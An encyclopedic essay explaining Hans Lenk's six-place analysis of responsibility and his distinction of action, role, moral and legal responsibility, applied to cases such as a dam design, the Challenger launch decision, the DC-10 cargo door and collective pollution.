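# Hans Lenk's typology of responsibility: action, role, moral and legal responsibility

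## Stating who is responsible for what, to whom and by which standard

Hans Lenk's typology of responsibility is a scheme for analysing statements of the form "X is responsible". Lenk (1935–2024), a German philosopher, held that such a statement has no definite meaning until the speaker specifies what X is responsible for, to whom, before which judge and by which standard. He distinguished four main kinds of responsibility, which arise from acting, holding a role, morality and law. With his colleague Matthias Maring, he also drew up rules for ranking these responsibilities when they conflict. He was thinking mainly of engineers and scientists, but the scheme applies to anyone who acts.

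Lenk first became known as a rower, winning gold in the German eight at the 1960 Rome Olympics. He was professor of philosophy at Karlsruhe, a technical university, from 1969 to 2003, and died in the city on 30 July 2024. Grunwald (2024), in *On the death of Hans Lenk*, traces his work on the ethics of engineering back to the early 1970s and gives him some of the credit for the guideline on technology assessment that the Association of German Engineers adopted in 1989. Lenk wrote much on these questions alone, but he also worked regularly with two others. He edited *Technik und Ethik* ("Technology and Ethics", 1987) with Günter Ropohl, a philosopher of technology, and worked with Maring on the concept of responsibility from the 1980s onwards. Grunwald adds that later debates, including those on synthetic biology and artificial intelligence, took Lenk's analysis of responsibility as a precedent.

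Lenk's typology grew out of a worry about the power of technology. In a 1981 lecture, *Herausforderung der Ethik durch technologische Macht* ("The Challenge to Ethics from Technological Power"), he complained that German philosophers had neglected the ethics of technology, while technology had given people the means to harm others with whom they had no dealings, including people not yet born. He called for an extended conception of responsibility. But extending a term tends to make it vaguer, and Lenk directed much of his later writing against this vagueness. In an essay for Maring's collection *Verantwortung in Technik und Ökonomie* (2009), he objected to blanket talk of "technological responsibility" in large projects. He argued that finding a single scapegoat does not usually settle who is responsible for such a project, and that neither a political formality nor the law can settle it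 alone.

In a note to his chapter in Mieg's *The Responsibility of Science* (2022), Lenk wrote that his diagrams of the types of responsibility "probably" first appeared in 1982, in his book *Zur Sozialphilosophie der Technik*. They appeared again in *Technik und Ethik* in 1987.

### The six places

Lenk defined responsibility as a logical relation with six places. "Gives", by comparison, has three, since someone gives something to someone. A statement of responsibility is complete only when all six places are filled. A *bearer* (a person or an organisation) is responsible for a *matter*, which may be an action, its results, a state of affairs or a task. The bearer is responsible towards an *addressee* and before a *judging instance*, the person or body that judges or sanctions. The judging instance applies a *criterion*, such as a law, a job description or a moral rule, and the relation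 holds within a *domain* of activity.

In his encyclopedia entry *Responsibility: German Perspectives* (2005), Lenk gives the example of a driver at a traffic light. In *Responsibility and Technology* (2002), Lenk and Maring also discuss an engineer who designs a dam. They name her possible addressees and criteria and leave the other places open, but these are not hard to fill.

| Place | Driver at a traffic light | Engineer designing a dam |
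|---|---|---|
| Bearer | the driver | the engineer |
| Matter | stopping at the light | the design |
| Addressee | other motorists and pedestrians | supervisor, employer, client or general public |
| Judging instance | police or courts | the client at handover, or a court after a failure |
| Criterion | traffic laws | technical correctness, safety, cost or feasibility |
| Domain | driving a car | design work on this dam |

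In the driver's case, it is fairly obvious who is responsible for what, to whom and by which standard, and people can speak of responsibility without noticing these separate elements. The engineer's case is harder because there are several people she could be responsible to and several standards that could apply. Suppose her dam comes in on budget but with a thin safety margin against a rare flood. She has met her responsibility to the client, judged by cost, but not her responsibility to the residents of the valley, judged by safety. These judgments are compatible because they concern different people and standards.

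What someone is responsible for can also vary. Lenk and Maring point out that a dam may break because of a wrong calculation, negligent or even criminal work, poor craftsmanship or cheap material. Who is responsible is likely to depend on the cause, since the engineer is responsible for her calculations and whoever bought the cement for its quality.

A quarrel that Lenk recounts in his chapter for Mieg shows why it helps to state the terms of a responsibility. In 1984, two years before the Chernobyl disaster, he wrote in his university's magazine that no individual could really bear the responsibility for a major technological project. He asked what use it was if the manager of a nuclear plant resigned after the worst accident. A physicist at the Jülich nuclear research centre replied angrily that, for the technician, the worst accident was a design specification. The law required that such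 an accident be kept under control, he wrote, and a prosecutor could enforce that duty. Lenk thought that his critic had missed the point. The physicist had taken statute as the criterion and the courts as the judging instance, and had considered only accidents that the designers had foreseen. Lenk was asking about harm beyond the design, for which no resignation or conviction could make amends. Both used the word "responsibility" without specifying these terms, which hid their real dispute. They could agree about every legal duty of a reactor technician and still disagree about whether those duties covered everything that might happen.

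### Whether the relation needs six places

Lenk wrote that, to his knowledge, the Polish logician J. M. Bochenski was the first philosopher to treat responsibility explicitly as a relation. In Bochenski's version, which is shorter than Lenk's, someone (S) is responsible for an action (A) to another person (O), written R(S, A, O). The everyday statement "S is responsible for A" has only two places, but it is a fragment of this three-place statement. It is true when there is somebody to whom S is responsible for A.

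In *What is Responsibility?* (2006) Lenk called this correct but incomplete. He went further because he understood responsibility as an obligation to justify oneself. The German word *Verantwortung* comes from a verb that meant "to answer", probably to an accusation. Someone who answers an accusation answers to a person who will accept or reject the answer, and that person needs a standard for judging it. The relation therefore includes a judging instance (J) and a criterion (N, for norm). With the domain, or context (C), the full relation is R(S, A, O, J, N, C). Lenk usually spoke of "five or six" places.

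Lenk conceded that the addressee and the judging instance can be the same person, as when a client both orders the work and decides whether it is acceptable. The two places are still distinct, just as "admires" has two places even when a man admires himself. They would be a single place only if the same person or body filled both in every case, which is not so at the traffic light. The driver owes it to pedestrians to stop, but a court judges whether he did. The pedestrians he endangered have a claim against him, but the power to convict him belongs to the court.

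A fair test of any place is whether changing it alone can change the verdict. The criterion passes easily, as the dam shows. So does the judging instance, since a police officer and a court can reach different findings about the same driver under the same statute. The domain does less well. Traffic law by its own terms covers people who drive, so once the criterion is spelled out, the domain adds nothing. It helps mainly when the criterion is very general. "Protect the public" would make the engineer answerable for almost anything that happens near the dam, and the domain limits her responsibility to the design, excluding how others run the sluices twenty years later. But describing the matter more narrowly would have the same effect, so the domain is the place Lenk could most easily have given up of the six.

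Mieg, introducing the volume that contains Lenk's chapter, uses only three elements: someone is responsible for something to someone else. This is the same relation as Bochenski's, and Mieg adds that speakers can shorten it further when the context is clear. In the philosophy of law, W. Lang, whom Lenk cites, also found a bearer, a receiver and an object at the core of the concept, which otherwise varies between branches of law.

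The most developed rival comes from Ropohl, Lenk's old co-editor. His chapter in Maring's collection sets out a table with seven rows: who answers, for what, for which consequences, on what grounds, before what, when and how. Each row has three entries. For example, the entries for "who" are the individual, the corporation and society; those for "for what" are an action, a product and an omission; and those for "when" are before, during and after the event. A type of responsibility is any selection of one entry from each row, which gives 3⁷ = 2,187 types. In liability, for instance, an individual answers for the foreseeable consequences of an action, under state law, before a court, after the event, and passively, because others call him to account. People usually expect a different type of responsibility from engineers, in which the individual considers the foreseeable consequences in advance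 and of her own accord, guided by moral rules and answering to her conscience.

Ropohl's table separates an act from its consequences, which Lenk groups together under the matter, and it adds time. Lenk listed the distinction between responsibility before and after the fact as secondary, outside the core relation, along with the distinctions between formal and informal sanctions and between what one must, ought to or may do. This is a little surprising, because in his 2009 essay he criticises lawyers and the public for treating responsibility as a search for culprits after the event, and asks for more attention to the future. Still, the relation can include time without a seventh place if one describes the matter as past or future, as in "the dam she designed" or "the dam she is to design".

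The omissions in Ropohl's table are more serious. It has no row for the domain, which matters little, but it also has none for the addressee, so there is no direct way to separate what the engineer owes her client from what she owes the people in the valley. Ropohl would perhaps not have minded. He advised leaving role responsibility out of the ethics of engineering because the Mafia too has well-defined roles and tasks. He also thought that what superiors expect of an engineer matters less than what she can answer for once she has understood what society expects. If only society's expectations count, a row for the addressee is unnecessary. But an engineer under pressure from an employer has at least two parties to answer to, and her difficulty is that they want different things. Even the simple case of the traffic light requires both an addressee and a judge, whereas Mieg leaves out the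 judge and Ropohl the addressee.

### The judge in the moral case

The most serious problem for Lenk's relation is that morality has no identifiable institution to judge responsibility, as courts do in law. Ropohl's table lists conscience in that role. Lenk doubted that this could be enough, since conscience is how people attribute responsibility to themselves, and judging by conscience presupposes a criterion. A driver with a lax conscience, for example, would judge himself leniently.

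Lenk turned instead to Immanuel Kant, who held that one should act only in ways that one could want as a law for everybody. On this view, a person who acts wrongly is answerable to humanity as a whole. Lenk called humanity "a kind of ideal court", not one that could hear cases or pass sentence, and so he described moral responsibility as an idealised concept of attribution. Other people can condemn a wrongdoer in public, but morality cannot enforce a sanction. Lenk warned against the habit of turning moral questions into legal ones to obtain a sanction.

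Lenk acknowledged a problem with this answer in his chapter for Mieg. Humanity, society and the law are abstractions, and nobody can give an account to an abstraction. Responsibility towards an idea therefore "remains a metaphor", however effective the metaphor may be. This is a considerable admission, because he had defined responsibility by the duty to justify oneself before an instance. A critic can say that an imaginary instance adds nothing, since "humanity would condemn this" seems to mean no more than "this breaks a norm that binds everyone", and that the sixth place is therefore not distinct from the criterion in moral cases.

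Lenk's 1981 lecture contains the materials for a partial reply. Where the people affected are alive and within reach, they can demand reasons themselves, so the addressee and the judging instance coincide, as Lenk allowed. The residents below the dam, for example, can do this without a metaphorical court. For those who cannot speak, such as future generations, Lenk proposed procedures of discussion and voting in which advocates or trustees represent their interests. An engineer can explain herself in person to the bodies that carry out these procedures. But Lenk also accepted the philosopher Robert Spaemann's argument that neither a majority nor even the consent of everyone affected can rule out an unjust decision. Since actual judges of moral questions can be wrong, the ideal court still has a use, though more as a standard for assessing their judgments than as a judge itself.

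### Describing and holding responsible

A statement of responsibility that fills all six places can still be used in two ways. A speaker may *describe* someone as responsible, reporting that a norm already assigns the matter to that person, as in "the driver is responsible for stopping at the light". Or the speaker may *hold* someone responsible, calling that person to account and passing judgement, as in "the driver is to blame for the collision". In practice people tend to do both at once, but Lenk regarded the second, normative use as the basic one because it brings out the ethical side of action.

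Lenk cites the philosopher Elisabeth Ströker's observation that a person can have a responsibility without taking it on, take on one he does not have, or be blamed for something that was never his responsibility. He also draws on J. L. Mackie's *Ethics* (1977) to distinguish whether a driver ran a red light intentionally from whether and how to hold him responsible. The first is a question of fact, for psychology to settle if anything can. The second is a moral or legal question that the facts alone do not decide. For example, strict liability holds people responsible for harm they did not intend, while small children act intentionally without bearing full responsibility.

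Lenk concluded that responsibility is something people attribute by interpretation. He drew on the social psychologist Fritz Heider, who studied how people explain one another's behaviour, and on the sociologist Alfred Schutz. When a dam fails, an investigator, a judge or the engineer herself attributes responsibility by applying a general pattern to the case, rather than finding it in the physical evidence. The participant and the outside observer may apply the pattern differently.

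Lenk denied that responsibility is whatever people choose to make it. Attributions rest on social norms, some of which bind everyone and are backed by sanctions, and a driver who calls his fine a mere interpretation will still have to pay it. This shows that attributions have real effects, but not that they are justified. A gangster who betrays his boss also fits the relation, with a bearer, an addressee, a feared judging instance and, as Lenk himself remarked of the Mafia, a very strict code. Lenk wrote that responsibility is relative to a system of norms, but he also believed in a moral responsibility that is the same for everyone. The two views are compatible only if some systems of norms have a better claim than others to supply the criterion, and the relation itself does not determine which. Lenk and Maring describe responsibility for the results of one's actions as at first only a formal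 pattern, which acquires content when someone connects it with the duties of a role, with the law or with universal morality.

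## Sorting a case into action, role, moral and legal responsibility

After filling the six places, one still has to ask which kind of responsibility the statement expresses. Lenk and Maring arrange the kinds on two levels. The upper level is *action responsibility*, the formal pattern that covers acts, omissions and their results. On the lower level, role, moral and legal responsibility give this pattern its content. The engineer may answer for the same calculation to her employer under her job description, morally to the residents of the valley, and legally to a court.

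Lenk and Maring compare these kinds to the ideal types of the sociologist Max Weber, which are simplified concepts for analysing untidy cases. They call the kinds on the lower level "mostly disjunct", yet they insist that several can apply to one act. Both statements can hold if the kinds are separate by definition. For example, a job description and a statute are different things, but both can forbid the same shortcut. In *Technikbewertung* (1996), Lenk and Maring add that conflicts of responsibility typically arise from such overlaps. An act therefore needs a separate assessment under each kind that applies, and these assessments may conflict.

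### Action and role

Lenk's diagram of action responsibility starts with the ordinary case of people answering for what they do, and it also includes what they fail to do. Responsibility for *prevention* combines the two, as when a test engineer must intervene before harm occurs. Responsibility can also cover *long-term conduct* rather than a particular act, as when parents bring up a child. People may also act *for an institution*, and Lenk separates what they answer for as its representative from what they answer for personally.

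*Role responsibility* comes with a job, task or position. It is formal when a contract, job description or law sets out the duties, and informal when they arise from habit or agreement. Lenk also lists care for those who depend on the role holder, and loyalty, which people may owe to an elder statesman, for example, even though no document requires it. Some roles also bring liability, as when parents may have to pay for damage their children caused.

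Many role duties have little to do with morality. Lenk (1998), in *Distributability Problems and Challenges to the Future Resolution of Responsibility Conflicts*, called a responsibility "ethically neutral" if it does not affect anyone's life or well-being. Such duties still bind *prima facie*, meaning unless a weightier obligation overrides them. His example in the encyclopedia entry *Responsibility* is being on time for an appointment, which mainly helps an organisation to run smoothly. But if a surgeon is late for an emergency operation, punctuality also becomes a moral duty because it affects a patient's life.

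### Moral responsibility

For Lenk, *universal moral responsibility* is responsibility for the well-being of the people or other living beings that one's actions affect. He and Maring follow the philosopher John Ladd, who described it as a relation between two parties in which what one party does, or ought to do, significantly affects the other's well-being.

Moral responsibility is *direct* when it arises from the situation in which someone acts, and *indirect* when it concerns remote consequences, often combined with other people's actions. Lenk and Maring illustrate the indirect form with the DC-10 airliner. In 1972 three inspectors at the Long Beach factory approved modifications to the lock of a cargo door, although nobody had done the work. In 1974 a Turkish DC-10 crashed near Paris. The inspectors were far from the accident in time and place, but their job was to catch such faults.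 People also have a moral responsibility *towards themselves*, since their own well-being may be at stake.

Lenk adds a *higher-level* duty to keep contracts, fulfil formal obligations and follow professional codes. This duty holds only if the contract or code does not contradict a weightier moral norm. In his chapter for Mieg, Lenk notes that American engineering codes have included public safety, health and welfare since 1947.

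This duty is hard to reconcile with the definition. If everyone has a moral duty to keep agreements, then even the neutral duty to be punctual becomes a moral one. Lenk could reply that the appointment is neutral and only the promise to keep it is moral. But breaking a trivial promise may leave everyone as well off as before, so well-being cannot explain why breaking it is wrong. He needs either a wider definition of moral responsibility or a narrower duty to keep promises.

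In Lenk's account, moral responsibility differs from the other types in three ways. It concerns well-being, by which Lenk means the state of body and psyche. It is universal, applying equally to anyone in the same situation. And nobody can delegate it or reduce it by sharing it. People can still have different duties at a given moment, because their situations differ. A role may put one person in a position to see a danger that others miss, but anybody else in that position would have the same duty to act.

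These marks separate moral responsibility fairly well from role responsibility, but less well from criminal law. The law against homicide also protects life, binds people generally and does not let a killer transfer his guilt to a volunteer. A clearer difference is that only the law has the power to enforce sanctions. The conditions for guilt also differ. Lenk mentioned a principle in Japanese environmental law under which statistical correlations between pollution damage and nearby factories are considered when attributing responsibility. He thought this might be a workable basis for compensation, but not for moral guilt, which seems to require an actual causal contribution and either conscious motivation or at least negligence.

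### Jonas on care and past deeds

Care appears in Lenk's scheme as both a role duty and a moral one. The philosopher Hans Jonas gave it a much larger place in *Das Prinzip Verantwortung* (1979), translated as *The Imperative of Responsibility*. Jonas took a parent's responsibility for a child as his model. He argued that whoever has power over a dependent being is responsible for its welfare, and that technology has given people this kind of power over nature and future generations. According to Lenk, Jonas at first wanted this responsibility to replace the traditional kind, which concerns guilt for past deeds.

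Lenk agreed that responsibility had to grow with power, and had written in the same year that "extended possibilities for action" bring "extended responsibilities". But he rejected the idea that responsibility for care should replace responsibility for past deeds. He reports in his chapter for Mieg that Jonas gave way in discussion and accepted that people remain responsible for what they have done. This is Lenk's own account, but his position is the stronger one regardless. A driver who injures a stranger must answer for it even if the stranger never depended on him for care. A retired engineer no longer has power over her dam, but she can still be to blame for a careless calculation. Guilt for past deeds, however, does not explain why parents must feed a child they have never harmed. Both kinds of responsibility are necessary, so care extends responsibility, as Lenk said, without replacing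 responsibility for past deeds.

### Legal responsibility

Lenk admitted that he had no clear typology for *legal responsibility*, because different areas of law use different concepts. For German law he listed five elements instead:

- **Addressee of the norm:** the one whom the law binds. Criminal law addresses individuals, while civil law also addresses legal entities such as companies.
- **Instance:** courts in criminal law; individuals, arbitration bodies or courts in civil law.
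- **Subjective requirements:** culpability, such as intent or negligence, though warranties and strict liability also appear here.
- **Type of conduct:** an act, an omission, or the conduct of a role such as that of a contractor or a parent with custody.
- **Legal consequences:** penalties and damages, but also rewards such as tax benefits, or no sanction at all.

The "addressee of the norm" is the bearer in Lenk's six-place relation, not the addressee to whom the bearer owes something. Strict liability fits oddly under subjective requirements, since it holds people liable without fault. Subjective requirements still matter, however. In German law, for example, children under seven are not liable for damage they cause, whatever they intended.

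### The Challenger launch decision

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Lenk and Maring describe the case as a clash between engineers and managers. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, warned NASA that rubber sealing rings would break in freezing weather. Robert Lund, whom Lenk and Maring describe as deputy director of the engineering department, supported them. His superior Jerry Mason then told him, "Take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat". Lund agreed to the launch, and NASA's project leader authorised it. Lenk and Maring ask whether everybody was responsible, or only NASA, or each person to some degree, but they do not go through the people one by one. The sorting that follows applies their scheme and is not their own verdict.

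The report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) confirms the remark about the hats but corrects much of the rest. Lund was Thiokol's vice president for engineering, and Mason was the senior vice president for its Utah operations. The engineer Roger Boisjoly feared that cold would harden the rings and make them seal too slowly. On the evening before the launch, Lund told NASA by teleconference that Thiokol advised against flying with the rings below 53°F (12°C), the coldest they had been on any earlier flight. This limit was well above freezing, and the forecast for the launch was about 26°F (−3°C).

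Lenk and Maring also leave out the pressure from NASA. George Hardy, a senior engineer at its Marshall Space Flight Center, said he was "appalled" by the advice but would not launch against it. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, disputed the reasoning. Thiokol's staff then left the call for half an hour to confer. During this break, Mason spoke to Lund about the hats. Afterwards another vice president, Joseph Kilminster, read out a recommendation to launch and signed it. The senior NASA officials with authority over the launch testified that they had never heard of Thiokol's objections.

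| Person | Action | Role | Moral duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roger Boisjoly | argued against the launch; did not object again when the call resumed | to assess the seals and advise managers | to warn of a danger to the crew that he could see |
| Allan McDonald | prompted the teleconference; argued with NASA managers for a delay | to represent Thiokol's rocket motor project at the launch site | to pass on the danger and press for an answer |
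| Robert Lund | presented the advice against launching, then joined in reversing it | to give the company's engineering judgement | not to expose the crew to a risk he had no good reason to accept |
| Jerry Mason | called for a management decision and asked Lund to change hats | to run the Utah operations and settle disagreements | not to put the company's interests before the crew's lives |

Boisjoly met the duties of his role. He showed photographs of soot that had leaked past a seal on an earlier cold flight, and he stopped only when he saw that nobody was listening. He testified that managers had a right to hear an engineer and then decide, but on Lenk's view he could not hand over his moral responsibility for the crew to them. When the call resumed, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. William Lucas, the director of Marshall, later said he would have objected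 to the launch had he known that Thiokol's engineers opposed it almost unanimously. One more protest might have mattered, although Lucas said this with hindsight, and Boisjoly had good reason to think that he had done all he could.

McDonald went on arguing at the Kennedy Space Center while his colleagues conferred. He told the NASA managers that he would not want to explain to a board of inquiry why he had approved a flight outside the conditions the motor was qualified for. After the call he also raised the ice on the launch pad and the rough seas where ships were to recover the boosters. His one contribution on the call itself came just before the break, when he asked Kilminster to consider Hardy's point that a second ring was in position to seal if the first one leaked. This was less helpful, because Hardy took it as an argument for launching.

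Mason was asking Lund to judge by the criterion of a different role. This was strange even in terms of roles, since Lund was there as head of engineering. His moral responsibility did not depend on either role, so switching roles could not remove it. Lund explained that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that its rockets were ready, but that evening it was trying to prove that they would fail, which it could not do. He conceded that he should have noticed the reversal. If moral guilt requires at least negligence, his admission is evidence of negligence, though not of indifference to the crew.

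Mason's case is harder to judge because it depends on his motive. He cited tests in which rings still sealed after technicians had cut large pieces out of them. If he believed these tests were sufficient, he made an error of judgement, perhaps a negligent one. If he wanted to please NASA, he put a role duty above a moral one. The Commission found that Thiokol's management had changed its position "to accommodate a major customer", which supports the second explanation. But this finding was about the management as a group, and Mason testified that NASA's comments had made little difference to him.

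None of this establishes the legal responsibility of any of the four men. The Commission was an inquiry and could not convict anyone. A legal verdict would need an applicable law, a competent court, conduct that the law covered, and proof of whatever intent or negligence it required. The verdict could differ for the four men and for the company. Boisjoly's silence, for instance, would count in law only if he had a legal duty to speak.

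Looking only at the last evening also leaves out responsibility for long-term conduct. NASA had classified the rings since 1982 as a part whose failure could destroy the shuttle. After damage to a seal in 1985, Mulloy restricted launches and then waived the restriction six times in a row. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident concluded that managers at NASA and Thiokol first failed to recognise the problem with the joint, then failed to fix it and finally accepted it as a risk. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, the Commission held that managers there and at Thiokol knew or should have known of the hazard. "Should have known" is the language of negligence, and it applies to years of decisions as well as to Mason's half hour with Lund.

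### Whether these are four kinds

Lenk's list of responsibility types varied. In 1996 he and Maring named four "dimensions or levels", with religious responsibility as a possible fifth. In the encyclopedia entry *Responsibility* he named three levels (action, role and universal morality) and placed legal responsibility under role. His chapter for Mieg lists nine types, including liability, pedagogical responsibility and "composite responsibility".

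Much of this variation is harmless. Lenk himself suggests that liability is a form of legal responsibility, pedagogical responsibility belongs to the roles of teachers and parents, and a composite of several kinds is not a further kind. Placing legal responsibility under role responsibility is a more serious problem. It suits contracts and parental custody, but the law against theft binds people whatever position they hold. Lenk calls being a citizen a role in the same entry, but that law also binds tourists. If being subject to the law counts as a role, the word no longer excludes anything. The version that treats legal responsibility as a separate type, alongside role and moral responsibility, is better.

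The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart divided responsibility differently. In *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968), he distinguished four senses of the word, using the example of a sea captain who was responsible for his passengers' safety, got drunk and lost the ship. The captain had *role-responsibility* for the passengers. He had *causal responsibility* for the loss, a sense that can also apply to a storm. He had *liability-responsibility* if he deserved punishment or blame or had to pay damages. He had *capacity-responsibility* if he could understand and control what he was doing.

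Role responsibility is the only one of Lenk's kinds that closely matches one of Hart's. Lenk's action responsibility combines causing a result with having to account for it, while Hart separates the two. Hart's division is clearer here, because the cold helped cause the Challenger accident but only people can answer for it. Hart also treats capacity as a separate kind of responsibility, whereas Lenk treats it as a precondition. Hart puts legal and moral liability under one heading, though he distinguishes them within it, and both concern what someone deserves or owes for their conduct. Lenk's moral responsibility also applies before there is anything to blame someone for, so it includes what Lund owed the crew before the launch.

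Janina Loh (2019), in *Responsibility and Robot Ethics*, raises a difficulty for any such list by arguing that moral, legal and political responsibility differ in their normative criteria and would be better called domains of responsibility. The rule against killing, for example, can be a moral rule, a religious command or a law, depending on the context. If that is right, "moral" only specifies what fills one of the six places in Lenk's own relation, and his typology adds nothing to that relation.

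Lenk's best reply is that changing the criterion usually changes the entries in other places too. When Lund's conduct is a moral matter, he must answer to the crew, among others, no court has the final word, and he cannot pass his responsibility to Mason. When it is a matter of his job, he answers to the company, his superior judges him, and another manager can take over the task. A kind of responsibility is then a typical combination of entries, which is close to what Lenk meant when he wrote that the types arise by specifying the general scheme. Loh could answer that the criterion determines these other entries, since the law determines which court has jurisdiction and who may act for whom. Even then, the names of the kinds are useful reminders of how much changes with the criterion.

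The reply works less well for role responsibility. People acquire tasks through their roles, and Lenk accepted that the resulting duties may be moral, legal or neutral. "Role" therefore describes where a duty comes from, while "moral" and "legal" describe the standard that applies to it. Lenk placed all three side by side on his lower level, but they are not alternatives in the same sense. Lund's duty to give an honest engineering judgement came from his role and was also a moral duty.

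## Finding which kinds can be shared, delegated or passed to organisations and machines

Much of the harm that engineers and managers answer for results from the work of many people, and Lenk held that the kinds of responsibility differ in how they can be shared or handed over in such cases. Several people can split a bill for damages, and someone with a task can hand it to a colleague. But people can share moral responsibility only in the sense that each of them bears it, and no one's part is reduced because others bear it too. Lenk called this *co-responsibility*. He thought Ladd's term "group responsibility" was misleading because the individual members bear the responsibility.

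### The barrel of water

Lenk illustrates the problem with a story from the economist W. A. Jöhr. The wine-growers of a village wanted to thank their vicar, and each agreed to pour two litres of his best wine into a barrel. At the celebration, the first glass from the barrel contained pure water. Each grower had evidently poured in water and counted on his neighbours' wine to hide it. Lenk asks whether everybody is responsible, or nobody individually, or each to a certain degree.

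Suppose fifty growers together owed the vicar a hundred litres. Each could settle his share of the debt by delivering two litres, but their wrongdoing does not divide in this way. Each grower broke his own promise and deceived the vicar, and his wrongdoing would have been just as great if only ten neighbours had cheated with him.

People in large groups nevertheless tend to feel less responsible. Lenk and Maring call this the dilution problem, and Lenk elsewhere calls it "Large Committee Irresponsibility". It can affect what people do as well as how they excuse themselves afterwards. In his chapter for Mieg, Lenk mentions research on American Everest expeditions in which groups took riskier decisions than their members would have taken alone, sometimes with their own lives at stake. Lenk and Maring recommend that firms consult outside experts and appoint someone to argue the opposing case.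 These measures make it harder for members to evade responsibility, but they do not determine how much responsibility each member bears.

### Delegation, orders and the DC-10

Lenk and Maring offer ten working hypotheses about responsibility within organisations. People can delegate tasks and powers, along with the role responsibility attached to them, but not their moral responsibility. They may also remain responsible for a task they have delegated. Giving an order and carrying it out are both actions, and obeying an order does not generally excuse the person who carries it out. Moral responsibility depends on power, influence and knowledge, so it usually increases with a person's position in the hierarchy. One can say a director is more responsible than a clerk, but not that she bears 80% of the responsibility.

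Three inspectors approved changes to the DC-10's cargo door that nobody had made. An inspector could have asked a colleague to examine the door, but he would still have had to answer for his own approval. If a supervisor had told the inspectors to sign, the supervisor would also have been responsible, but the inspectors would still have been responsible too. How serious the wrong was also depends on what they knew, because signing without looking is negligent, but signing while knowing that the work had not been done is worse.

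Lenk also blames the management of Convair, a subcontractor on the DC-10, for failing to correct dangerous conditions. Managers who knew of a danger and could have had the design changed were more responsible than an inspector at the end of the line, because they had more power. Their greater responsibility does not reduce that of the inspectors. The blame cannot be divided in fixed proportions the way a court could divide the damages between the firms.

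Suppose a single refusal to sign would have kept the aircraft on the ground until someone fixed the door. Each inspector could then have prevented the crash, so none of them can excuse themselves by blaming the other two. Lenk calls a failure to act "causally sufficient" for a harm if acting would have prevented it. Strictly speaking, the failure is a necessary condition rather than a sufficient one, because the crash also required the door to give way in flight. The difference matters under a rule of Bochenski's, which Lenk reports elsewhere, that whoever brings about a sufficient condition is responsible for the result, while whoever supplies only a necessary one is at most responsible for making it probable. By that rule, the inspectors would be responsible only for making a crash more likely.

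That is less of an excuse than it seems. Lenk cites the philosopher Paul Thompson, who argued in a 1985 article on the DC-10 that imposing a risk on others is itself an act for which a person can be responsible. The inspectors imposed such a risk when they signed, regardless of how many colleagues also signed or how many other people later made mistakes.

### Whether responsibility can vary without shrinking

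Lenk wanted everyone in a system to bear co-responsibility "in proportion to their practical influence", and he did not want that responsibility to shrink as the number of people grows. He admitted in 1998 that combining these two requirements still needed much work. He and Earl MacCormac had begun to apply methods from graph theory, which would measure how central each person's position is.

The two demands contradict each other if the amount of responsibility is fixed, because every new participant takes some of it from the others. But Lenk does not need to assume this. Each person's responsibility could depend only on that person's own power, influence and knowledge, so a fourth inspector would add to the total without reducing the other three's responsibility. This also explains why percentages are unsuitable, since they divide up a fixed total.

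However, each member's influence usually falls as a group grows, so if responsibility follows influence, it shrinks too. If a committee decides by majority and the other members are each equally likely to vote either way, a member's vote decides the outcome half the time on a committee of three, about a quarter of the time on a committee of eleven, and only about 8% of the time on a committee of 101.

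Lenk's view is easier to defend if the two demands concern different things. A member who votes for a dangerous project is fully responsible for that vote, and neither the other votes nor the size of the committee excuses her. Her influence determines how much more one could have expected of her. The chair could have ordered more tests, while a junior member could perhaps only have objected. This reading fits most of what Lenk wrote, but not his remark that people who bear responsibility jointly may each bear it "fully or partly". It also makes the member responsible only for her own conduct, not for everything the committee caused, which may be less than he wanted.

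### Many small harms

The reading fails for the dying forests of continental Europe, a case that troubled Lenk more. Everyone who drives a car or heats with coal or oil adds to the pollution, but each contribution is too small to do harm by itself. Lenk and Maring call this the accumulation problem. It differs from dilution because nobody coordinates the contributions. The wine-grower broke a promise and the inspector gave a false approval, so each did something wrong whatever the others did. Driving, however, would not be wrong if few people did it.

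The German ethicist Felix Hammer suggested calling this "innocent irresponsibility". Lenk thought this excused people too easily, since the damage is man-made. He held that people are co-responsible according to their participation, but he expected little from appeals to conscience. Someone who gives up driving bears the whole burden and leaves the forest no better off, while others gain from her restraint. Lenk therefore called for legal sanctions, financial incentives and clearer property rights in public goods. If he is right, the main moral duty of a driver who knows about the damage is probably to support such rules, and legislators, who have more power, have a greater duty to make them.

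Emissions below the permitted limit usually create no legal liability, so Lenk was interested in a Japanese rule that uses statistics to attribute pollution damage to nearby factories. By his account, the rule dates from the case of Minamata disease, a form of mercury poisoning, and requires a firm that denies responsibility to prove that its emissions are harmless. Lenk also considered making all the relevant firms in a region jointly liable for the entire damage, so that victims could sue any of them and the firms would divide the cost among themselves. He saw that joint funds can create new traps, since a careful firm may end up paying for a careless one, and suggested that premiums should reflect the hazard each firm creates.

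If three factories emit 60%, 30% and 10% of a pollutant that causes €10 million of damage, a court could order them to pay €6 million, €3 million and €1 million without knowing which factory's smoke killed which trees. The victims would get their money, and if new evidence cleared one of the firms, the others could repay it. But Lenk did not accept such percentages as proof of moral guilt, because they do not show that anyone at the third factory, for example, caused harm, knew of it or was careless. "Adjacency and guessing", he wrote, can never prove a causal origin. Other evidence, such as warnings that a firm ignored, might show that it was guilty.

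### Organisations as bearers

A claim against a factory is usually against the company rather than any particular person in it. Lenk believed that companies, states and professional associations have a *corporate responsibility* of their own, which can be moral or at least "analogous" to moral responsibility. He called it secondary because an organisation acts only through its members, and ranked it below personal moral responsibility.

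This put him at odds with the American philosopher Peter French. In his chapter for Mieg, Lenk rejects the view, which he attributes to French, that a corporation is a "moral person" comparable to a legal person. He says little there about why, but he and Maring had given a reason in 1996, when they wrote that the important question was how to influence corporations' conduct, not whether they are persons in a metaphysical sense. One way is to shame corporations in public, an idea Lenk and Maring took from French. Their example is from June 1995, when protests and a consumer boycott stopped an oil company from sinking its Brent Spar platform in the Atlantic.

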